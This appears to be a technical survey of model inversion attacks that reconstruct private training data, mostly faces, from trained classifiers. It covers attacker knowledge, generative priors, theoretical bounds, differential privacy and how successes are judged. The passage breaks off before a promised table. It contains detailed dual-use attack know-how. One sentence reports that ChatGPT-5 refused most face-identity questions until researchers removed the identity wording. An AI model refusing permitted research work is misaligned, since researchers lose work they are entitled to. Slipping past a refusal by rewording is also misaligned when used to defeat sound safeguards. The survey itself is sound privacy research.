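# Model inversion when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model or its training data

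## What model inversion is and what an attacker may know

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained model to reconstruct its private training data or infer sensitive facts about them. The model might be a hospital's diagnostic classifier, a face-recognition service or a text encoder inside a search engine. Owners tend to guard the training data but share the model, assuming that the model alone reveals little about the data. The attacker starts from an output, such as a person's name, and searches for an input that would produce it, whereas an ordinary user supplies an input and reads the output.

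In the best-known example, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart rebuilt faces from small face-recognition models. They trained the models on a public database of 40 people, using seven of the ten black-and-white photographs of each person. Given a photograph, each model returns a confidence score for each of the 40 people, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the photograph is to show that person. The attacker had a name but no photographs. The attack started with an all-black image of about 10,300 pixels. In each of up to 5,000 rounds, it computed which small change to each pixel would raise the score for that name, then made those changes.

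Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then saw each reconstruction next to five real photographs and had to pick the matching person or say that nobody matched. For the simplest model, they answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was among the photographs, they identified the person up to 87% of the time. They were less accurate with the blurrier faces from the two networks with hidden layers, but still at least twice as accurate as guessing.

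### Four goals under one name

The 2015 attack produced one image per name, closer to a composite than to a copy of any of the seven photographs. The most common goal in work on images is to recover a typical image of a class. How much that image discloses depends on the class. It shows a person's face if the class is one person, but reveals almost nothing about anyone if the class is "dog".

Recovering a particular training record is much harder. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use the strictest definition, in which the attacker must rebuild the whole training set, record for record. They ran ten published attacks on image models, and none achieved an exact reconstruction. The reconstructions also covered a smaller share of the training images as the training set grew, which they take as a sign that the attacks pick up general features of the data and miss the details of individual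 images.

In attribute inference, the attacker has all but one field of a person's record and wants to infer the missing one. The 2014 study that introduced model inversion, which concerned doses of the drug warfarin, had this goal, and Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) study the same problem for classifiers. In the basic method, the attacker tries each possible value for the missing field, runs the model on each completed record, and keeps the value whose prediction best fits the known outcome, after allowing for how common each value is. This method requires a short list of possible values, so it cannot reconstruct a face.

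The remaining goal is to recover the input behind a given output. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, give the example of people who post the scores they got from a face-rating service. Someone who collects those scores could try to recover the photograph. The photograph need not have been in the training set, so the attack may expose someone who used the model but contributed no training data. Recovering a sentence from its embedding, the fixed-length vector that a model computes to represent a text or image, is another example of this goal.

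The literature often mixes these goals. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify the 2015 face attack as recovering individual samples, while Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, say it produces a class-representative image. With seven similar portraits per person, an individual sample and a class-representative image may look much alike, which is perhaps why the confusion has lasted. The term "data reconstruction" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues use it for recovering the input behind an output, and Wen and colleagues use it for recovering the training set.

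Model inversion, as used here, excludes some related attacks. In membership inference, as *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined it, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Model stealing copies a model's behaviour, usually by training a substitute on its outputs, and does not try to recover the training data. Gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from the gradients that participants exchange while training a model together, which someone attacking a finished model never sees.

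### The search as a formula

Attacks that rebuild images one target at a time mostly solve some version of the same problem:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L\big(f(G(z)),\, y\big) + \lambda R(z)$$

Here $f$ is the target model, the one under attack, and $y$ is the output the attacker starts from, such as the label for one person. The image generator $G$ is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called the latent vector, into a picture. So $G(z)$ is a candidate picture, and $f(G(z))$ is the target model's output for it. The loss $L$ measures how far that output is from $y$. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the wanted person, which is zero when the score is 1 and grows without limit as the score falls towards 0. The penalty $R(z)$ rises as the picture becomes less plausible, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The expression "arg min" stands for the $z$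 that makes the whole sum smallest. This value is $z^*$, and the reconstruction is the picture $G(z^*)$.

The 2015 attack on the simplest model uses this formula without the generator, so $z$ is the image itself. The loss is one minus the score, and there is no penalty.

That version failed on deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *The Secret Revealer*. First, once a network has even one hidden layer, the function the attacker minimises has many separate dips, and a search that always moves downhill easily gets stuck in a poor one. Second, when every pixel is free to vary, nothing keeps the search near recognisable pictures. A deep network will give some patterns of static a high score for a given person, and the search finds them. Wen and colleagues used the 2015 method to make images that looked like noise, yet a separate classifier used to judge them gave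 them confidence above 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues added the generator. In the first stage of their attack, the attacker collects public face photographs and uses them to train a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that makes pictures with a discriminator that rates how real a picture looks. The public photographs are auxiliary data, meaning data that resemble the private data without including them; in these experiments no person appeared in both sets. In the second stage, the attacker keeps the generator fixed and searches over its input $z$, using the discriminator's rating as the plausibility penalty. Zhang and colleagues weighted the match to the target person 100 times as heavily as realism, ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, and kept the result that matched best. A generator used this way is called a generative prior because it confines the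 search to realistic images before the target model's output is considered.

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) studied why it helps so much to optimize a generator's input $z$ instead of the pixels directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each one. They found that $g$ is very noisy and aligns only slightly better than a random vector with the directions in which the generator's images vary. When the attacker takes a step of size $\eta$ in $z$ instead, the image changes by approximately $-\eta J J^{\top} g$, where $J$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each entry of $z$. Multiplying by $J J^{\top}$ keeps only the changes the generator can produce.

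The generator therefore supplies much of what appears in the pictures. A generator trained on faces will produce a sharp, plausible face whatever the target model contains, so sharpness is poor evidence of a leak. The extent of the leak depends on how much of the likeness to the right person came from $f$.

### Searching for each target, or training an inverse

With the formula above, the attacker has to start a new search for every target. The alternative is to train a second network that maps outputs back to inputs. In Yang and colleagues' version, the attacker sends each auxiliary image to the target model and stores it with the returned scores. The attacker then trains an inversion network on these pairs to reconstruct each image from its scores, using squared pixel error as the loss. Once trained, the network can turn any list of scores into an image in a single pass. Yang and colleagues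 cite timings from earlier work of about 5 milliseconds per image for such a pass and about 6 seconds for a search.

Many services return only the highest few scores, and an inversion network trained on complete lists produces nonsense when most of the list is missing. Yang and colleagues avoided this by cutting the training lists in the same way. If the service reveals the top two scores, the list (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0) during training. Against a classifier of 530 people, the resulting network needed only the top ten scores to return faces that Yang and colleagues judged recognisable. Some detail was lost. With 10 or 50 scores, a face photographed from the side came back facing forward. Cutting the list to a single entry leaves only the class, and the same network returns a typical face for that class, which is a different goal from the list above.

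Training the inversion network takes one query per auxiliary image, and the public face collection in this experiment held 195,727 images. After that, the attacker needs no further queries for any target whose scores they already have. A search needs no queries in advance, but without the model's weights it needs new ones for every target. Which approach uses fewer queries overall depends on the number of targets.

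### What the attacker may know

Zhou and colleagues treat an attack with no prior knowledge as a limiting case, and note that even the pioneering studies typically gave the attacker some starting information, such as a name or the other fields of a record. These advantages vary independently.

The attacker's level of access to the target model gets the most attention. With full access, the attacker has the weights and architecture and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker can only send queries and read the confidence scores, and *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) distinguishes services that return every score from those that return only the top few. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which most small changes to an image leave unchanged. This can change the attack's goal as well as its difficulty. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025)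 explains that many different inputs share one label, so the attacker aims for a representative input rather than the exact one. Other models return embeddings instead of classes. Some attackers cannot query the model at all and work from leaked or released outputs.

Fredrikson and colleagues examined how much longer the attack takes without direct access to gradients. An attacker without the weights can estimate a gradient by changing each pixel slightly and observing the score, which takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,000 queries per step. On their simplest model, the attack took about a minute per face and produced images that looked identical to those obtained with full access. For the two larger networks, they estimated 50 to 80 days per face at 70 milliseconds per query. The network with one hidden layer had needed roughly 3,100 steps under full access, which implies more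 than 60 million queries for one blurry portrait. When they rounded the simplest model's scores to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding. Using a generator reduces the number of queries, since a latent vector usually has far fewer entries than an image has pixels.

An attacker may know the model's architecture but not its weights, which *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls the gray-box setting. Knowing the architecture can help the attacker build a surrogate model, a local copy trained to imitate the target's outputs, whose gradients the attacker can compute. *Turning Black Box into White Box* describes attacks that identify an unknown architecture from a list of candidates, using clues such as training-loss plots or power consumption.

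To link a reconstructed face to a person, the attacker has to know what the labels mean. In 2015 the attacker knew which output belonged to which person. If the service had returned "class 17", the same search would have produced a face with no name attached. The attacker also has to know roughly what kind of data the model handles to choose auxiliary data. Not knowing the number of classes is less of an obstacle. Yang and colleagues suggest sending in varied images and counting the distinct answers.

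Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers with no auxiliary data, attackers with data from a similar distribution to the private set (faces in general) and attackers with data from the same distribution. Any difference between the auxiliary and private data is a distribution shift. Yang and colleagues varied this shift and found that reconstructions looked better the closer the auxiliary images were to the private ones. Faces of other people still worked well as auxiliary data. The attacker's network also reconstructed the handwritten digits 5, 6, 7 and 9 fairly accurately, although its auxiliary training set contained none of them. Auxiliary pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave poor results against a face classifier.

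Some attackers already have part of the record. In attribute inference, they know every field but one. For images, they may have a blurred or partly masked photograph, which Zhang and colleagues allow as an optional extra input. Attackers also have a query budget, which is the number of queries they can afford or are allowed. Most of the commercial services in the 2015 study charged by the query. Zhou and colleagues add that services may limit the rate of queries, and that a large number of queries shows up as unusual traffic.

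### "Black-box" and other unreliable labels

Papers often use "black-box" as shorthand for all of this, but the word's meaning varies between them. Fredrikson and colleagues used it for a model that customers could query but not download, and their attacker also had published error statistics and the overall frequencies of values in the training data. In *PPO-MI* (2025) it means access to scores, and label-only attacks are a separate category. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) uses it whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. The black-box attacker in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) receives face embeddings and has a public face dataset. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) covers models split between a device and a server, and its black-box attacker sees the network's intermediate features, which ordinary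 customers of a prediction service do not get.

The term "white-box" is also ambiguous. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some work labelled black-box is really gray-box because the attacker holds part of the training data. It defines white-box access to include the entire training set, which would leave a model inversion attacker with nothing to recover.

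An attacker with limited knowledge in one respect may have more in another. Of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues tested, two need data resembling the private set but no inside access to the model, five need inside access but no such data, and three need both. The attacker in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) has only query access and no auxiliary dataset, but it tries to infer only one field of a record and already knows all the non-sensitive fields and every value the missing field could take.

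| Attack | Access to the model | Auxiliary data | Other advantages | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues, faces | Full; scores in a slower variant | None | The person's name | A typical face for that name |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | Public faces of other people | Optionally, a blurred or masked photograph | A face for one identity |
| Yang and colleagues | Scores, perhaps only the top few | Public faces of other people | The scores from a victim's photograph | The photograph behind those scores |
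| *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* | Scores and label | None | All non-sensitive fields, and the possible values of the missing one | One sensitive field |

An attacker who never queries the model may still have some of its training data. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovers text from released embeddings without querying the encoder that made them, starting from a small leak of the encoder's training data.

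## What theory says an attacker with partial knowledge can recover

Every reconstruction mixes what the attacker already believed about the private data with what the model's answers add. Bayes' rule describes the mixture:

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(a)}$$

Here $x$ is a candidate for the private record, and $a$ is everything the attacker has observed, whether a few labels or all of the model's weights. The prior $p(x)$ is the probability the attacker assigned to $x$ before observing $a$. The likelihood $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability of observing $a$ if $x$ were the true record, and $p(a)$ only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The search formula in the previous section is roughly the logarithm of this rule. The loss takes the place of the likelihood, and the generator and realism penalty take the place of the prior.

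If two candidates explain the observations equally well, an attacker can choose between them only by using the prior. Classifiers often produce such ties. The face models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked reduced about 10,300 pixels to 40 scores. That is too few to determine every pixel, so a vast number of different images share any given list of scores.

### Ambiguity under full access

Even the complete weights can leave the training data undetermined, as Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved for one family of attacks. Once certain simple networks have trained for long enough, their weights $\theta$ approach a weighted sum over the training records:

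$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

$\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label of record $x_i$ (+1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is that record's weight in the sum. The attacker knows $\theta$ and looks for records that make the equation hold.

Suppose two training records have the same label and activate the same neurons in a two-layer network. They enter the sum only through $\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2$ and the total weight $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, so replacing them with a single record at their weighted average, with the same total weight, leaves the sum unchanged. The network's parameters are therefore consistent with both the true pair and a blended record that was never in the training set. Reversing this step splits one record into two false ones. If the training records don't vary along some direction of the input space,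 as when every image has black corners, the false records can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones.

To test whether this matters in practice, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 synthetic points at distance 1 from the origin and started the attack from various distances. All runs fitted the equation about equally well, with final losses between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved further from 1. In another experiment, the researchers shifted the pixel values of small photographs before training. After a shift of 0.5, the attack still recovered vague features of a few images. After a shift of 5, it failed completely.

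The prior that made the attack work in these experiments was only the usual range of pixel values, which anyone attacking an image model knows. Refael and colleagues concede that a secret shift is not a provable defence, because an attacker might work out the range from the model itself.

### How much one label can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the answers can add. Take a face classifier that covers 8,631 people and returns only the most likely name. If all names are equally likely to come back, one answer carries $\log_2 8631 \approx 13.1$ bits. Otherwise it carries less, according to the entropy formula

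$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$. If one label comes back half the time and the others share the rest evenly, the figure is 7.5 bits. If one label comes back 90% of the time, it is 1.8 bits. An attacker who varies an image slightly and checks only whether the label is still the target's gets at most 1 bit per query, and much less when the answer is nearly certain in advance.

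The ceiling sometimes rules an attack out. Suppose the private record is one of a million equally likely candidates and the attacker may ask one question, which has 8,631 possible answers. The attacker can then prepare at most 8,631 different guesses and will be right at most 0.86% of the time. Two questions give about 74 million possible pairs of answers, which is more than the number of candidates, so the ceiling no longer restricts the attacker.

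Bit counts alone don't predict how many queries a real attack needs. An uncompressed colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits, the most that about 7,500 labels could convey. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, or at least three labels. The photograph figure ignores the attacker's prior, which already excludes nearly every arrangement of pixels that isn't a face, and it assumes the attacker needs an exact copy when a likeness may do the harm. The three-label figure assumes that each query divides the remaining candidates evenly among thousands of answers, and there may be no known way to construct such queries. Successive answers also overlap, and much of what they reveal concerns the model's general behaviour rather than the private record. A service that returns all 8,631 scores as 32-bit numbers can reveal at most about 276,000 bits per query, nearly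 three times the size of the photograph, yet one list of scores doesn't generally determine the photograph.

### Attack games

A more useful quantity is the attacker's improvement over someone who never had the model. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues built this comparison into *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (2016), which defines an attack as a game played in two worlds. In both, chance picks a record $z$ from the training set, and the attacker receives some side information and tries to guess a fact $\tau(z)$ about the record. In the first world the attacker $A$ can also query the model $f$. In the second, a different attacker $A^*$ cannot. The advantage is the gap between their success rates:

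$$\text{advantage} = \big|\Pr[A^{f}(v) = \tau(z)] - \Pr[A^{*}(v') = \tau(z)]\big|$$

The side information $v$ and $v'$ may differ. When Wu and colleagues expressed the warfarin attack in this form, for example, only the attacker with the model knew the patient's actual dose. An advantage measured this way includes whatever the dose alone would have revealed, so it overstates the model's contribution.

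The game has an exact solution when the model's inputs and output are all yes-or-no values, every combination of inputs is equally likely, and the attacker knows the output and every field but one. If changing the unknown field would change the output, the attacker can work out the field's value. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess. The advantage is therefore half the field's *influence*, the probability that flipping it changes the output. No attacker can do better, and the result doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

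Small errors in the side information can ruin this attack. The most vulnerable model is one that outputs whether the number of "yes" fields is odd or even, because flipping any field changes the output. An attacker who knows 20 of 21 fields recovers the last one every time. If each of the 20 is correct with probability 95%, the formula of Wu and colleagues puts the success rate at only about 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Few real models are this fragile, but the example shows how much an attack can depend on knowing the other fields exactly.

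In the full-access version, the attacker receives the model's layered structure and may see values passing between layers. Wu and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no fact about the inputs, there is a model whose layers exchange only one bit at a time but which still reveals that fact with certainty to an attacker who inspects it once, at a point of their choosing. The number of layers in their construction doubles with every added bit of input and exceeds two million for 20 bits. The construction proves that narrow channels inside a model don't guarantee privacy, but it has little bearing on how much an ordinary network leaks.

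### An attacker who knows every record but one

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an attacker with nearly complete knowledge. This *informed adversary* has the trained model's weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, which it tries to reconstruct.

This attacker can recover the missing record exactly if the model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each training record pulls the model's weights in some direction, and at the end of training these pulls cancel out, after allowing for any penalty on large weights. The attacker can therefore compute the pulls of the known records and work out the pull of the missing one. That pull is a multiple of the record itself, and the attacker can find the multiple using the model's constant term. The attack works equally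 well whether or not the model overfits.

Neural networks needed a method that uses more computation. The attacker adds one candidate image to the known records, trains a model on them, and repeats this for thousands of candidates. The attacker then trains a second network to map a model's weights back to the added image. Balle and colleagues judged success by mean squared pixel error, and required the reconstruction to be closer to the target than any image the attacker already held.

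| What the attacker has | Error, handwritten digits | Error, small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest image already held (the bar to beat) | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Weights and all the knowledge above | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Raw scores on a few hundred images, no weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Weights, but not the random values training started from | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Hiding the weights weakened this attack only a little, but hiding the random starting values defeated it. Training five million models with varied starting values did not help the attacker. The target networks were tiny, and by default they trained without the usual random sampling of the data, so the exact numbers won't apply to larger networks. But a model's starting values are often available to attackers, since anyone can download them when a company fine-tunes a public model.

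### Differential privacy and reconstruction robustness

Differential privacy limits what even this attacker can learn. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's effect on training and adding random noise. Protection is stronger when $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, is smaller. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

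This inequality assumes nothing about the attacker, so it holds whatever the attacker knows. When $\delta = 0$ and the attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates, Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the model as the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The inequality keeps that ratio between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. Side information changes the prior odds but not these bounds. A large query budget doesn't loosen the bounds either, because every answer is computed from a model that already satisfies the guarantee.

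To turn this into a statement about reconstruction, Balle and colleagues defined *reconstruction robustness*. Let $\pi$ be the attacker's prior over the missing record $Z$, let $D_-$ be the known records, and let $\ell$ measure the error of a reconstruction. Training is $(\eta, \gamma)$-robust if, for every $D_-$ and every attack $R$,

$$\Pr_{Z \sim \pi,\; \theta \sim M(D_- \cup \{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma.$$

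In words, no attack gets within error $\eta$ of the truth with probability above $\gamma$. The size of $\gamma$ depends on a baseline $\kappa$, the success rate of the best guess that ignores the model altogether. For $\delta = 0$ the result is simply

$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If a blind guess at a face succeeds one time in a million, $\varepsilon = 8$ limits any attack to a success rate of about 0.3%. For a yes-or-no field with even odds, $\kappa$ is one half, and the formula gives no limit once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.69. The same trained model can therefore have a strong guarantee against rebuilding images and almost none against inferring a single attribute. The calculation assumes that $\pi$ is correct, and an attacker with a mistaken prior can only do worse.

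*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) proves roughly where the protection runs out. It uses a variant of differential privacy with a single parameter $\rho$, which also caps the average information the model can reveal about the missing record at $\rho$ natural units, or about $1.44\rho$ bits. According to the paper, $\rho \approx 1.05$ implies the commonly reported budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. At that $\rho$, the model can reveal an average of at most about 1.5 bits about the record, however many 13-bit labels the attacker collects.

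For a record of $d$ numbers with a bell-shaped prior, equally spread in every direction, their general bound simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error of the attack}}{\text{expected squared error of the best blind guess}} \ge e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has $d = 12{,}288$, so at $\rho = 1.05$ the attacker's error is at least 99.98% of the blind guesser's. But Cairney-Leeming and colleagues gave an explicit attack on linear regression that works when $\rho$ is well above $d$, and it began to succeed on real photographs at about the predicted point.

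Real images vary far less than this prior allows, which helps an attacker who knows it. If the records lie in a flat $s$-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the transition drops from $d$ to $s$. Auxiliary data could plausibly supply this knowledge, and a generative prior plays a similar role for curved sets of images. However, the proof covers only flat sets, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave the curved case open.

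Two other papers from 2026 also measure how much better an attacker does than guessing from the prior. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) divides the attacker's reconstruction error by that of the best guess from the prior, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful from training. This attacker sees the noisy weights throughout training. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) extends a bound on the gain over prior guessing to an attacker who sees only the output of training and none of the other records.

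### Giving the attacker less

Assuming the strongest attacker is always safer, as Desfontaines acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, but the people who run these systems frequently complain that differential privacy reduces usefulness and adds complexity. If real attackers know less, less noise might be enough. *Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between the attacker's knowledge and the protection as not well understood.

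*Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) considers, mainly for membership inference, an attacker who knows the other records but doesn't have the record in question. This attacker can check whether the model looks as it would without that record, but can't compute how it should look with it, and so makes more errors than one who has it. A similar earlier analysis, *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022), found that minimally weakening the attacker improved the effective guarantee from $\varepsilon = 0.95$ to 0.37 in one setting.

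Developers can use that margin to improve accuracy. When Kaissis and colleagues reduced the noise to match the weaker attacker, accuracy on a ten-class image task rose from 67% to 81% at a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 1. On a harder image task with a looser privacy budget, the gain was two percentage points. However, if an attacker later obtains the missing information, only the ordinary guarantee applies, and reducing the noise has already weakened it.

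Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, compared three attackers on medical images. The worst-case attacker has the target image itself. The relaxed attacker has a method that returns either a perfect reconstruction or a failure, and must decide which it is. The realistic attacker has almost no information about the data. They calculated upper limits on the success rate for the first two and ran an actual attack for the third. They counted an image as reconstructed if its structural similarity to any of the attack's outputs exceeded 80%.

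| Dataset and budget $\varepsilon$ | Model quality | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | "Realistic" attack, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology scans, 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Radiology scans, 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Radiology scans, $10^{12}$ | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Radiology scans, no noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin photographs, 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
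| Skin photographs, no noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours, 20 | 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| Liver tumours, $10^9$ | 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Liver tumours, no noise | 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Quality is the correlation between predicted and true values in the first two datasets, and the overlap between the predicted and true tumour in the third. A budget of 8 lowered quality by about three points on the dataset of over a million radiology scans, and brought even the worst-case limit close to zero. On the dataset of only 131 liver scans, a budget of 20 ruined tumour detection, and the worst-case limit was still 74%.

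Ziller and colleagues conclude that training sensitive models without any differential privacy is negligent, since even enormous privacy budgets stopped the attack and barely reduced performance. This is a persuasive case for adding a little noise, but $\varepsilon = 10^{12}$ gives no meaningful mathematical guarantee. The 0% success rate shows that one strong attack failed, and a better one might succeed. The 100% success rate against models without noise doesn't transfer to ordinary model inversion either, because the attacker in the study could tamper with the model during training and read its gradients, which a customer querying a finished model can't do.

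### From the worst case to the ordinary case, and back

An attacker with less information can't beat the best attacker with more, because the better-informed one could always ignore the extra information. So a limit on the informed adversary's success rate also applies to any less informed attacker who is after the same record, by the same measure of success. A limit on the improvement over guessing may not apply to them. Balle and colleagues point out that limits on how far an attacker's beliefs can move don't hold in general for less informed attackers, unless the records are independent of one another.

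Photographs of one person are not independent. Suppose a training set contains seven photographs of each person, as in the 2015 face experiments. The informed adversary already has six photographs of the target, so there is little left to learn about the face. An attacker who starts with only a name could learn the face from the model, even though the guarantee holds for each photograph. The guarantee is weaker for all seven photographs together. At $\varepsilon = 1$ per photograph, the maximum factor by which the model can change the attacker's odds rises from $e \approx 2.7$ to $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$.

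A successful worst-case attack is weak evidence of danger from ordinary attackers. The exact attack on logistic regression depends on subtracting all the other records, so an attacker missing many of them has far more unknowns than equations. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues list attacks without the remaining training data as an open problem, and suspect that success against richer models will depend on the model's capacity. The formal limits on privacy loss can also be far too pessimistic. According to *That which we call private* (2019), the actual loss in real applications may be many orders of magnitude lower. Most deployed models have no such limit, because the guarantee requires deliberate randomness in training.

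Wu and colleagues stress that differential privacy allows a model to learn correlations, provided no single participant changes them much. It is not meant to hide facts about a whole group. If a gene affects the right dose of warfarin, a useful dosing model has to reflect that relationship, and an attacker can apply it to a patient who was never in the training data.

Face recognition is a difficult case because the group is one person. A developer could treat all of someone's photographs as a single record and guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ for that record. But the model would then behave almost identically if the photographs had shown somebody else, so it could hardly recognise the person.

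The guarantee also covers only training records, so it does not extend to the photographs behind the face-rating scores that people post.

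## How image experiments count a success, and what recounting found

Most deployed models come without a privacy guarantee, so evidence about their exposure comes mainly from attacking test models and counting how often the attack works. When the private data are faces, counting successes means judging whether each reconstruction shows the right person. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues paid people to make that judgment. Almost all recent experiments use a second classifier instead, a practice that began with Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack.

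### The standard judge

Researchers train this second classifier, the judge, on the same private photographs as the target model and for the same task, naming the person in a photograph. They attack the target model, give the reconstructions to the judge, and report the share for which its top answer is the intended person. Most papers call this share "attack accuracy". Most results come from two sets of celebrity photographs: FaceScrub, with 530 people, and CelebA, from which researchers usually take the 1,000 people with the most photographs. The judges do well on real photographs. The ones Peng and colleagues trained for their main experiments named the right person in 96.53% of FaceScrub test images and 94.87% of CelebA ones.

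The target model's own score can't show whether an attack succeeded, because the attack searched for images that the model scores highly. *DiffMI* (2025), which presents an attack on face recognition, argues that a match on models not used in the search is stronger evidence of a recovered identity. Such a match also matters to an impersonator, whose image has to work on other systems.

Papers often report two other measures alongside attack accuracy. The nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance is the distance between the features a network extracts from a reconstruction and those it extracts from the closest private photograph of the target. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions' features with those of real photographs, so it measures realism but not whether a reconstruction resembles the target.

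Comparing pixels directly is less informative. The review *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) notes that a high similarity score may come mostly from the background, and that an imperfect image of a face can still identify the person. It recommends reporting re-identification accuracy alongside any measure of image fidelity.

### How the judge can be fooled

An attack can raise the target model's score for a name by making the face look more like the person, or by adding patterns that the model associates with the person but that people can't see. The search doesn't distinguish between these changes, since both raise the score. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, discuss these invisible patterns as "non-robust" features, which help a classifier name new photographs correctly but are unstable.

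If hidden patterns do most of the work, the result is an image $x'$ for which

$$T(x') = y \quad\text{but}\quad O(x') \ne y,$$

where $T$ is the target model, $y$ is the intended person and $O$ is an ideal observer. Security researchers call this a Type I adversarial example. (In the better-known Type II, a change too small for people to notice makes the model give a wrong answer.) Images that fool one classifier often fool others trained on similar data for the same task, and the standard judge is such a classifier by design.

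In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in practice. They gave the judge reconstructions that failed to capture the target's identity. In an attack on FaceScrub, the judge still assigned 89.04% of them to the target. As a control, they attached random FaceScrub names to photographs of unrelated people, and the judge assigned 0.94% of the photographs to the attached name. With a judge of a different architecture, the two rates were 73.95% and 0.22%.

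That gap is far too large to be chance, but the control is weak. An unrelated face resembles the person whose name it was given only by luck, while a failed reconstruction may still have the right sex, age and face shape. Since the judge has to pick one of 530 names, a partial likeness may be enough to put the target first. Hidden patterns and partial likeness could both contribute to the gap.

A result from Torp and colleagues also complicates the explanation. When they trained networks to rely on imperceptible features, attack accuracy under the standard judge fell from 84% to 6.5%. If such features always carried over from the target model to the judge, accuracy should have stayed high. Perhaps the image generator can't reproduce most of them.

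### Twenty-seven experiments, scored again

Ho and colleagues then replaced the judge with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that takes images as well as text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and told Gemini to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 93.84% of matching sets and 4.41% of mismatched ones. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until the researchers removed the wording about identity. Scoring about 72,000 reconstructions with Gemini cost roughly $21.

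The re-scoring covered 27 setups, four of them with a defended model. In all 27, the attacker had full access to the target model. The largest drops were on FaceScrub, where the Plug & Play Attack (PPA) fell from 91.39% attack accuracy under the standard judge to 28.37% under Gemini against one network. PPA searches the latent vectors of a high-resolution face generator. The table shows selected results, and its last row is a separate label-only test.

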